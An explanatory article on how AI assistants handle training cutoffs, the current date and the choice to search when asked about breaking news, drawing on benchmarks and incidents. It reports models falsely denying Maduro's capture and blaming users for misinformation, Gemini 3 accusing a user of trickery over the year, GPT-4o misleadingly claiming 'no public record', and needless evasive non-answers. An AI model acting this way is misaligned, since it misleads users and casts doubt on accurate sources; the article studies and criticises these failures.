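# How AI assistants signal knowledge cutoffs and search gaps while events are still unfolding

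## What an assistant can know about an event that is still unfolding

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to compose replies. People ask these assistants about many subjects, including news that is sometimes only a few hours old. An *unfolding event* is one whose basic facts people are still establishing and revising, usually in the first hours or days, such as an earthquake before anyone has counted the dead or a coup before it is clear who holds the capital. An assistant may have no information about such an event, and whether it can find any depends on parts of the system that the user doesn't see.

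A minority of people got news from chatbots in 2025, but the number was growing. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 surveys by the Reuters Institute and the Pew Research Center. Worldwide, 7% of news consumers used a chatbot for news every week, including 15% of those under 25. In the United States, about one adult in ten got news from chatbots at least sometimes. Roughly half of those American users had come across information they believed was wrong, and about a third found it hard to tell what was true. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so even a small share of them asking about the morning's news is a large number of people.

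### How a model's knowledge ages

A model's memory has an end date because its developer collects the text before training the model on it. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) used publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, synthetic data generated by other models, and possibly some data from users who had allowed it. The company removed duplicates, filtered the collection and *pretrained* the model on it, which means adjusting the model's many internal numbers until it predicts text well. Further training then made the model an assistant. The *training data cutoff* is the date of the latest material used in any of this training. The model has no memory of later events, although it may still guess at them.

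Months pass between the end of a model's training data and its public release, and people then use it for a year or more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a product page, lists June 2026 as the end of the model's training data, 1 September as its release date, and 1 September 2027 as the earliest date Anthropic may retire it. Each Claude model is a fixed snapshot, so this one's knowledge was two months out of date at release and will be at least fourteen months out of date at retirement. Older models also stay on sale beside new ones. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic's fastest and cheapest model was Haiku 4.5, whose reliable knowledge stopped in February 2025, a year and a half earlier.

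The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a training data cutoff and a *reliable cutoff* for every model. The reliable cutoff, which is never later than the training data cutoff, is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". *The next generation of Claude Models*, also from Anthropic, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which learned from public information through July 2025 but is at its best only through January 2025. For the six months in between, the model has some knowledge, with gaps. Its training data might record that a country voted in April but not who joined the cabinet. A likely reason is that people keep writing about any given month for years, so the latest months are still thinly covered when a developer gathers the text.

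The gap between a model's reliable cutoff and the end of its training data is five months for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, three for Opus 4.6, and zero for Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1, where Anthropic gives the same month for both. The equal dates are a little surprising, since recent text is still as sparse as it used to be. Anthropic's pages also disagree about Sonnet 4.6. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for ordinary users, gives August 2025 as the end of the model's training data, while the developer documentation gives that month as the reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the end of the training data. Someone who uses the help page to work out whether Sonnet 4.6 could have any record of an event may therefore be wrong by five months. For Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the help page does give the end of the training data.

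The table below gives the dates for recent models. Those for Claude come from the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* and from the earlier pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only a "knowledge cutoff". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. The date for that model comes from a software directory's listing, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Google's entry comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card, a short public data sheet. Google updated that card on 2 September 2026, according to the index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, and has since added one for a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon.

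| Model | Published cutoff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026, both reliable and training data | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | TrustList |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 reliable, January 2026 training data | Anthropic |
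| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 reliable, July 2025 training data | Anthropic |

The Gemini entry is the most candid of them. Google tells users to expect knowledge up to March 2026 on some subjects and only up to January 2025 on others, a difference of fourteen months within one model. A single cutoff date can hide that unevenness. A newly released model can also lack recent knowledge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, one day less than six months after its cutoff.

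The differences between these models hardly matter for a question about this morning, though, because every date in the table is months too early. An assistant can report on an unfolding event only by using information the model receives after training.

### What reaches the model after training

Newer information reaches the model by two routes. One is the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its website and phone apps. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a placeholder that the software fills with the current date and time, and it gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of June 2026. From these two dates, the model can at least work out how much time has passed since its cutoff. The prompt also includes a few pieces of news, such as that Fable 5.1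 is Anthropic's newest model. The model could hardly have learned this from its training data, which stop in June, because it was released in September.

In principle, a developer could add a line about this morning's earthquake in the same way, but someone would have to write it, check it and revise it as the death toll changed. No company could do that for every event users might ask about. This system prompt also applies only to Anthropic's own website and apps. An outside company that builds a product on the same model writes its own instructions, and if it leaves out the date, the model has to infer what day it is.

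The other route is web search, which supplies nearly all of what an assistant can know about an unfolding event. The assistant sends a query to a search system, which returns pages or extracts, and the model writes its reply with that text as input. This fetching of outside documents is called *retrieval*. It follows a *search decision*, an automatic choice between searching the web for a given question and answering from memory. Search must also be available. Users can switch it off on Claude's website and apps, and Anthropic warns developers that an administrator can disable it for a whole organisation, in which case a request for web search can fail even though the model supports it.

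AI assistants answer questions about recent news much more accurately when they can search, as Suzgun and colleagues found in an experiment over fourteen days in February 2026. Each day they took the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC News regional services and had a language model turn them into five-option multiple-choice questions. One question asked which city was hosting the second round of American-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. They put 2,100 such questions to six commercial chatbots, all with training cutoffs before the test began. In a comparison, the chatbots answered 89–97% of the questions correctly with search on and 51–61% with it off.

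The lower range, 51–61%, looks oddly high for questions about events the models had no record of. Blind guessing among five options would score 20%, so the models presumably also drew on background knowledge and a sense of which option sounded plausible. Real users don't supply options. When the researchers removed the options, on a single day's questions and with search still on, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average. Models relying on memory alone would therefore probably be less accurate on fresh news than 51–61% suggests. The same kind of guessing can also let a model with no record of an event write something that sounds right about it.

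### Five causes of a non-answer

When an assistant has no information about an event, its reply can take several forms. A *non-answer* gives no information about the event, whatever the reason. A *false denial* states that a real event did not happen, as ChatGPT's replies did in January 2026 on the day American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Suspended judgement* neither confirms nor denies that the event happened, and explains why. The non-answer is the vaguest of these. If a user has heard of an explosion at a harbour this morning and asks an assistant about it, any of five causes could lead to a non-answer.

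1. The event is later than the training data and nothing newer reaches the model. Example: the user is working in an office tool whose administrator has disabled web search.
2. The assistant could have searched and did not. Example: the software treats "what happened at the harbour?" as a question about local history and answers from memory.
3. The search found nothing, or the wrong thing. Example: it returns reports of a fire at the same harbour two years ago.
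4. Nobody has established the facts yet. Example: the user asks how many people died, and the fire brigade is still searching the quay.
5. The developer has told the assistant not to answer. Example: Meta did this with its assistant, Meta AI, after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024.

These causes can overlap. Every unfolding event is later than the training data, so the first cause on the list is always present, but the user notices it only when search is missing or fails. If relevant information exists but the assistant's search does not retrieve it, that is a *retrieval gap*. If reporters do not have a death toll yet, a search that finds none has still worked. A newspaper in that position can still publish what it has, stating its sources, the time and what it does not know. This is *provisional reporting*, and an assistant could do something similar.

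Nobody seems to have counted how often each cause is responsible. The nearest figure is from Suzgun and colleagues, who traced more than 70% of the chatbots' errors to retrieval failures, in which the system fetched the wrong source or nothing relevant. This suggests that failed searches are the most likely cause when search is on. But the researchers classified wrong choices on a test rather than empty replies. They also kept search on throughout the main test and used published articles that already contained the answer, so the other causes had little chance to appear.

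Instructions not to answer are the hardest item on the list to see from outside, and the only one that can amount to *suppression*, the deliberate withholding of information that the assistant has or could get. Developers write limits into system prompts. Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt, for example, bars help with weapons and malicious code, and the reproduction of song lyrics. It doesn't ban any news event, and its section on refusals begins with the statement that Claude can discuss "virtually any topic factually and objectively". It also contains a vaguer instruction that shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off". A user who asks about a massacre and gets two careful sentences can't tell whether that instruction affected the reply.

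An assistant can also become evasive as a side effect of training, without any written rule. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. One was dodging questions on sensitive political or social topics, or answering them too cautiously, which Sonnet 5.5 did slightly more often than most of the company's recent models. Many unfolding events are political and violent, so some non-answers about them may come from this caution.

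An assistant could reply "I don't have any information about an explosion at the harbour" in all five situations. The reply may well be accurate in the first four, and it may also be accurate under a ban if the ban stopped the assistant from looking. But the user would need to do something different each time. If search is off, someone has to turn it on. If the assistant could have searched but didn't, asking it directly to search may be enough. If it searched badly, naming the dock or checking the local paper's website might help. If nobody has the facts, the user can only wait, and if the developer has blocked the subject, the user has to go elsewhere.

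The assistant can report whether it has a search tool, whether it ran a query, and what came back. It can't see pages that the search failed to return. The local paper may have reported the explosion under the name of the dock, or no reporter may have filed yet. Or there may have been no explosion, and the user's question rests on a *false premise*, an untrue statement built into a question as if it were established. The search results can look the same in all three cases.

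## Why models misjudge their own cutoff and today's date

An assistant can report whether it has a search tool because its instructions list its tools. It can't look up its knowledge cutoff in the same way. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the model but leaves no dated record of the documents used. The model's answer about its cutoff therefore has to come from something it has read, such as a line in the system prompt, an example from the training that turned it into an assistant, or web pages about AI, which mostly describe older models.

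### Thin knowledge of the last months

The thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff is easy to see in OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training text is public and runs to December 2023. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the two collections the Allen Institute for AI used for pretraining, the years that appeared most often in phrases like "in 2008" were 2008 and 2010. By the end of 2023, people had been writing about 2008 for fifteen years but had only just started writing about the previous few months.

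The Stanford University researchers also checked whether the models' factual answers lagged. They picked 18 facts that change periodically, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics or the prime minister of the United Kingdom, and asked about each in three wordings. An answer of "PyeongChang" would mean the model was treating some time between 2018 and 2021 as the present, because Beijing hosted the Games in 2022. Models with no training beyond pretraining gave an up-to-date answer to only 4% of the questions and a real but outdated one to 81%. These were small models, so some of the lag may come from their size. But they mostly gave older answers even though their training text ran through 2023 and must have included many of the newer ones.

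### Finding the edge with dated news questions

Researchers can look for the point where a model's knowledge ends by asking it about events in date order and seeing where its answers go wrong. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) at the University of Lodz built such a test, *LLMLagBench*. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from the more widely covered stories. They then checked the drafts by hand and removed questions that were too easy to answer without having seen the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo. That left 1,713 questions, or about seven for each week. A typical one is who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

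Each model answered from memory and was told not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. Another model then scored every answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters. A statistical procedure then searched the scores, in date order, for sudden and lasting drops, each of which may mark where some part of the training data ends.

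Of the models the researchers discuss, xAI's Grok-4 shows the clearest cutoff. Its average score stayed near 1.7 until late 2024, when the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. This fits xAI's published cutoff of November 2024. The average score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell in steps, from 1.25 for events up to February 2023, to 0.93 from then until December 2024, and to 0.05 after that. The last drop is close to Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025, but the model had already been declining to answer nearly half the questions for almost two years.

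For each of five models, the table compares the developer's published cutoff, the cutoff the model gave when the researchers asked, and the dates of the drops that Pęzik and colleagues measured.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
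| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

When models get their own cutoff wrong, they put it too early. Of the 23 models in the full comparison whose developers have published a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. GPT-OSS-120B was off by almost three years. Its answer, September 2021, is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Many web pages must have quoted that date by the time OpenAI trained the newer model, which may have been repeating them. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that overcautious training is another possible cause.

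GPT-OSS-120B's measured drop also comes ten months before the cutoff date OpenAI gives. Thin coverage of the last months before that date could explain some of the gap. Outdated pages could explain more, since Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that even recent large web collections contain a lot of old material.

The early drops are harder to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues think they may correspond to separate phases of training, in which a developer trains a model on a large collection of text and later adds a smaller, newer one. But more than a dozen models from nine companies show a drop in February 2023, which would be a strange coincidence if the drops reflected each company's own training schedule. A change in the public web text they all used, or in the questions themselves, seems at least as likely.

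The researchers describe one scoring problem that bears directly on news. The boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. If asked for the date of his death, a model with an earlier cutoff might reply that he is still alive as of 2025, and the scoring model might accept this answer. The model can make this false denial without faulty reasoning, because all its training data described Foreman as alive.

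### Two measures of the current year

Even a model with an accurate idea of its cutoff needs today's date to work out how much it may have missed. Van Adrichem and colleagues used two methods to test how models represent the current year.

Their first test uses verb tense. A sentence that begins "In 1960 there" will probably continue with "was" or "were", while "In 2040 there" is more likely to continue with "will". A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could enter one year after another and add up two totals, one for "was" and "were" and one for "is", "are" and "will". The tense-based current year is the first year *y* for which

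p(past | *y*) < p(present or future | *y*)

In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the cutoff year estimated from grammar was off from the true end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which looks for the month whose texts a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. Grammar also dates a model much more accurately than its knowledge of Olympic hosts does. The researchers attribute this to training data pairing years with verbs far more often than it repeats any single fact.

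The second test is a direct question, in ten wordings such as "As of today, what is the year?" After pretraining, OLMo 2's answers were years too early, averaging 2011 for the smaller model and 2016 for the larger, and they varied with the wording. After *fine-tuning*, the further training on example conversations that turns a model into an assistant, every wording produced 2023. To find out where this answer came from, the researchers moved all the years in the example conversations forward by 200 and repeated the fine-tuning, and the model answered 2223.

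They also tried changing the year through the system prompt, which is how developers usually tell an assistant the date. They gave the smaller OLMo 2 model a system prompt containing "The current year is" followed by a year, and tested every year from 1900 to 2250. A version that had seen dated system prompts during fine-tuning gave the right year when asked in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its use of tense matched the prompt in only 1.7%. For a version that had not seen such prompts during fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

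The two results seem to depend on different processes. The model chooses the tense through the part of the network that processes the year in the sentence, much as it recalls a fact, but the researchers found no consistent route for the direct answer. When they edited the model's internal numbers to correct one result, the other hardly changed.

Anthropic puts the current date into the system prompt for its own apps. These results suggest that an assistant with such a prompt could give the date correctly and still write as if nothing had happened since its training cutoff. In December 2026, for example, it might describe an election held that November as upcoming, or call the most recent champion in its training data the current one.

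The 1.7% figure probably overstates the problem, though, because most of the 351 years are decades or centuries away from the model's training data, while an assistant in ordinary use has to cover a gap of a year or two. The tense-based year matched the prompt in about six cases, which must all fall between 2019 and 2030 because the tense-based year never went outside that range. The model therefore followed the prompt for about half of the twelve years close to its cutoff.

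Larger models did better, but not reliably. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B repeated the prompted year every time and used the matching verb tense for 53.3% of the years, the best tense result of any model. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B also repeated the year every time but used the matching tense for only 1.1%. The study tested no commercial assistants, and its largest model has 27 billion parameters. It is unknown whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 shows the same gap between repeating the year and matching the tense, or how much a preference for one verb over another affects a full reply about the news.

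### A profession of ignorance that depends on the prompt

A model can also deny knowledge that it may have. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's official cutoff is October 2023, and it gives the same date when asked. When the researchers asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was "no public record of a specific meeting" that year. They then added one line to the system prompt, giving the model's knowledge cutoff as November 2023, and asked again. GPT-4o correctly answered that the two presidents had met on 15 November 2023 at a summit in San Francisco.

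If the model already had information about the meeting, its first reply was wrong to claim ignorance, but that doesn't require an intention to deceive. GPT-4o would have learned during training to answer as if its knowledge ended in October, and the extra line moved that boundary by a month. Paleka and colleagues can't rule out a lucky guess. The official announcement came on 8 November, after the stated cutoff, but the press had discussed a possible visit in October, and a model could have worked out the most likely date from that.

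The results from *LLMLagBench* don't rule out either explanation. The same version of GPT-4o declined to answer 99% of the questions about events after its measured drop in late October 2023. A test that counts correct answers would therefore miss any small amount of later knowledge the model had. It could have some, because developers sometimes also train on users' ratings of answers, collected after the main training text.

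The wording of the first reply was a mistake under either explanation. GPT-4o had no record of a meeting, or behaved as if it had none, but it told the user that there was "no public record" of one, which was false. "I have no record of a meeting" would have been a statement about the model's memory only.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known case of a model getting the date wrong came in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Gemini 3 a day before Google released it on the 18th. The model's training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. When Karpathy told it that the year was 2025, Gemini 3 replied that it was still 2024, accused him of trickery and rejected his further attempts to prove the date, as The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After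 Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* recounts. Once the model could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised. It also wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

Other people had experiences similar to Karpathy's, which the press treated as comedy. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that, after his post, users described trying to convince language models of plain facts, such as who led a country. In the blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit nonfiction about recent AI news. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". Van Adrichem and colleagues also cite a September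 2025 report by the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the key events of December 2024. It replied that this date was in the future, although Google's documentation gave a cutoff of June 2025.

Nobody outside Google seems to know why Gemini 3 resisted so strongly. One commenter on the forum post *Gemini's hypothetical present* wondered whether the behaviour was a side effect of training against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker slips instructions or false claims into the text a model reads. A model trained this way might treat any surprising claim about its situation as an attack. This is speculation, and the rest of the evidence is a few anecdotes about models that Google has since replaced.

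Even so, the behaviour would be a serious fault in a model that people ask about the news. This morning's news all comes from after the cutoff, and much of it will be surprising. If a model treats the real date as a trick, it will also treat a true report as a false premise. Karpathy's arguments failed where a search worked, so a user may be unable to persuade such a model when it has no search.

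### How often models admit they don't know

A mistaken sense of the date would do less harm if models declined to answer whenever they lacked a fact. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has measured how often they do. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test, which consists of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One of them is the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The models can't search, and their instructions tell them that declining is better than a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. From these counts, Artificial Analysis works out what it calls the *hallucination rate*:

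incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declines, among those it doesn't get right. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 18. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%, although only 12% of its replies were false.

In autumn 2026, the leading models differed widely in how often they guessed wrongly. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 59% of the questions it didn't get right, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figure was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting, according to Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

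Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the same page, answering 79% of questions correctly. It also had the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of questions, out of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. So the most accurate model guesses about as often as GPT-6.2 Astra when it lacks the answer.

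These rates can change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the model that treated 2025 as fictional, had a rate of 88%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026, so older and newer figures aren't strictly comparable, but a fall from 88% to 4% is much too large for that change to explain.

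None of this measures how models handle fresh news, since fewer than 2% of the original questions concern facts that first became available in 2025. *LLMLagBench* comes closer. After their last measured drop, models declined between 13% (Google's small Gemma 3 4B) and 99% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of its questions. Both tests told the models to decline when unsure. Ordinary users rarely do that, although some developers include instructions in the system prompt for events after the cutoff.

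A low hallucination rate can also come from excessive caution. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and would have placed fourth by net score among the 36 models in the original test. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate doesn't show how often the model declined questions it could have answered, as GPT-4o may have done with the meeting in San Francisco.

Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with a poor sense of its own knowledge may also use tools such as web search when it doesn't need them and ignore them when it does. For a question about this morning's events, failing to search is much worse than searching needlessly, because the model then answers from training data that ended months ago.

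## When the assistant searches and when it answers from memory

A search tool helps only if something triggers a search, and the user usually has no part in that decision. In January 2026, whether a chatbot searched determined whether it reported or denied the capture of a head of state.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

OpenAI offers developers two ways to add web search. In the main one, the developer adds web search to the model's tools, and the model decides whether to use it based on the content of the prompt. In the other, a special search model always fetches web pages before it responds. OpenAI recommends this second option only for products that already depend on it.

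ChatGPT can search the web without being told to. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, which announced the feature in 2024, said that ChatGPT "will choose to search the web based on what you ask". The current help page, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, says only that ChatGPT "may" search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Users can also force a search by choosing it from the tools menu.

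A second program can indirectly influence whether the assistant searches. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a *router*, which sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons for longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals such as how often users switched models. If the router misclassifies a question as needing no tools, it might pick a model that is less likely to search.

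Developers don't have their assistants search every time, because searching costs money and makes the user wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge developers $10 per thousand searches, or one cent each. At that price, one search a week for each of ChatGPT's 800 million users would cost $8 million a week, although OpenAI presumably pays less for its own searches.

Companies name some of the inputs to the decision to search, but they don't disclose how much each one counts or how often their assistants search. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University made this complaint in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) adds that the process probably changes constantly and differs between platforms.

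Whether the assistant searched is easier to see. A developer using OpenAI's main interface gets a record of each search, usually with the query. A ChatGPT user may see links to sources. If a reply about this morning's news has no links, the model probably wrote it from memory. This isn't certain, because OpenAI says only that search-based replies "may include citations".

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

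On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of the technology magazine WIRED, asked several chatbots about it. He treated the capture as fact in his question.

Google's Gemini answered correctly. Anthropic's Claude first reported its knowledge cutoff, then searched the web. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

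Both false denials also suggested why the user might believe the event had happened. ChatGPT suggested "sensational headlines", "social media misinformation", and mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action. Perplexity wrote that any sensational claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". Neither had evidence that the user had seen misinformation. Presumably, each model was trying to explain a question about an event missing from its memory, and false rumours are a common reason for such questions.

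Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, written the same day, objected that Perplexity had missed existing accurate reports and then blamed the user. The Tow Center thought such replies could persuade people that someone had manipulated them. A reader who had just seen the news from a reliable agency would now have a second account that contradicted it and gave a reason to distrust it. A reply of "I have no record of this" would not have given the reader a reason to distrust the agency.

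The Tow Center calls Perplexity's reply "technically accurate" because it mentions late 2025. That seems generous, because the date applies only to the statement that Maduro was still president, and the denial of the invasion is undated.

### "Expected behavior" or "product defect"

WIRED described the wrong answers as "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a cutoff of September 2024. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, had told Barrett that models on their own are "inevitably stuck in the past".

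The Tow Center disagreed. On 5 January it put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the old training data can't fully explain the first answer. CJR blames "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools". It adds that OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic all advertise search as the way their products stay current. The Tow Center argues that if a company does that and its product doesn't search for a plain question about current events, the failure is "a product defect".

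This argument rests on one correct reply, and something other than the search decision could have changed in the meantime. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading Barrett's account and found that OpenAI had "apparently already patched this particular problem". He believes companies use many people to fix such errors one by one, but offers no evidence that this happened here. By 5 January there were also many more articles for a search to find.

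More coverage can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini and Claude had handled the question properly on the first morning. ChatGPT also seems to have stayed inconsistent. The Indian news outlet Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok about the capture for an article it last updated on 5 January. Most answered accurately, but ChatGPT's reply was ambiguous.

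Perplexity gave WIRED a different explanation. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, said the question had triggered a flag for "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that something in the wording or context made the system use less computing power on the question, which could have left it with stale data. Dwyer's explanation doesn't make clear whether the system flagged the question because it sounded unlikely. If so, the system used less computing power on the kind of question that most needed a search.

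WIRED is right about language models on their own, but OpenAI and Perplexity sell products that search, so the Tow Center has the better case about what users were entitled to expect. It is less convincing when it calls the query "straightforward", because the question was hard for software that had to determine whether to search the news, even though it was simple for anyone who had seen the news.

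### Why a surprise doesn't trigger a search

A search is worth making when

probability that memory is out of date × harm of a wrong answer > cost of searching

If a search costs one cent and a wrong answer does a dollar's worth of harm, the search is worth running when it has more than a 1% chance of correcting a wrong answer. But the model has to estimate that chance from memory that may itself be out of date.

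A model can be quite good at recognizing when predictable changes may have made its memory outdated. Its training data show that prices rise, champions lose and elections have winners, so a question about any of these suggests that newer information exists. But text from before September 2024 would have given a model no reason to expect an American raid on Caracas in January 2026. That text consistently described Maduro as president, so a question about his capture looked like it rested on a false premise. When an event is more surprising, the model's memory contradicts it more strongly, and the model has less reason to search.

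Donald Trump's return to office caused a similar problem. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Trump was the current president. Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that without this line, the model would deny he was president, because its training data included his false claim to have won the 2020 election. True reports that he was president resembled that earlier claim. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, which had newer training data.

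A model's stated confidence gives some indication of whether it is likely to be wrong about an older fact. In the August 2026 tests reported in the current version of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered 783 questions about facts from before their cutoffs and rated their confidence from 0 to 1. Without search, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.14. Low confidence is therefore a useful reason to search for an old fact. It doesn't help with a fact that has changed since the cutoff, because the model can be very confident in an answer that used to be right.

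### What later tests found

Two later studies measured how often commercial models search when they need to. Kale wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The models could search up to twice, but the instructions didn't encourage them to. GPT-5 mini didn't search on 12.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 6%, with GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in between. Every answer they gave without searching was wrong.

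These questions were about as easy to recognise as possible, since they asked about the current state of things known to change. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested how much such hints matter. They had a language model write 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, dates they believed were after the tested models' cutoffs. One asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Another 200 questions asked for textbook knowledge. Every question included the option "not enough information".

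OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched when answering at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the textbook ones, which is close to ideal. But 58% of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 textbook questions. The table shows how often each model searched when answering news questions with and without such a cue.

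| Model | With a time cue | Without a time cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

"What happened at the harbour this morning?" is probably more likely to trigger a search than "What happened at the harbour?", although someone who has just heard an explosion there might ask either. The researchers looked for cues such as "this morning" only after the experiment, and the questions with cues may have differed in other ways too.

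Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, didn't search on 152 of the 191 news questions with valid results, and for 90 of those 152 it chose "not enough information". When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. It often seems to have detected that it lacked the answer but not searched for it. To a user, this would look like a non-answer from an assistant that can't search. The instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts may partly explain this. Because of a coding error, GPT-5 mini never received that instruction.

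Searching doesn't always solve the date problem, either. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, chose "not enough information" 79 times after apparently searching. In 31 of those cases, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, much as Gemini 3 had treated 2025 as fiction. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that their software failed to pass the search results to the final answer, so the model may not normally behave this way.

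Neither study tested the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and neither separated surprising events from routine ones, such as a falling gold price or a new chief executive. Nobody seems to have repeated WIRED's test on a large scale with events that look implausible given a model's training data, so the failure rate for those events is unknown, though it is probably higher than the rates in these studies.

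### Making the search compulsory

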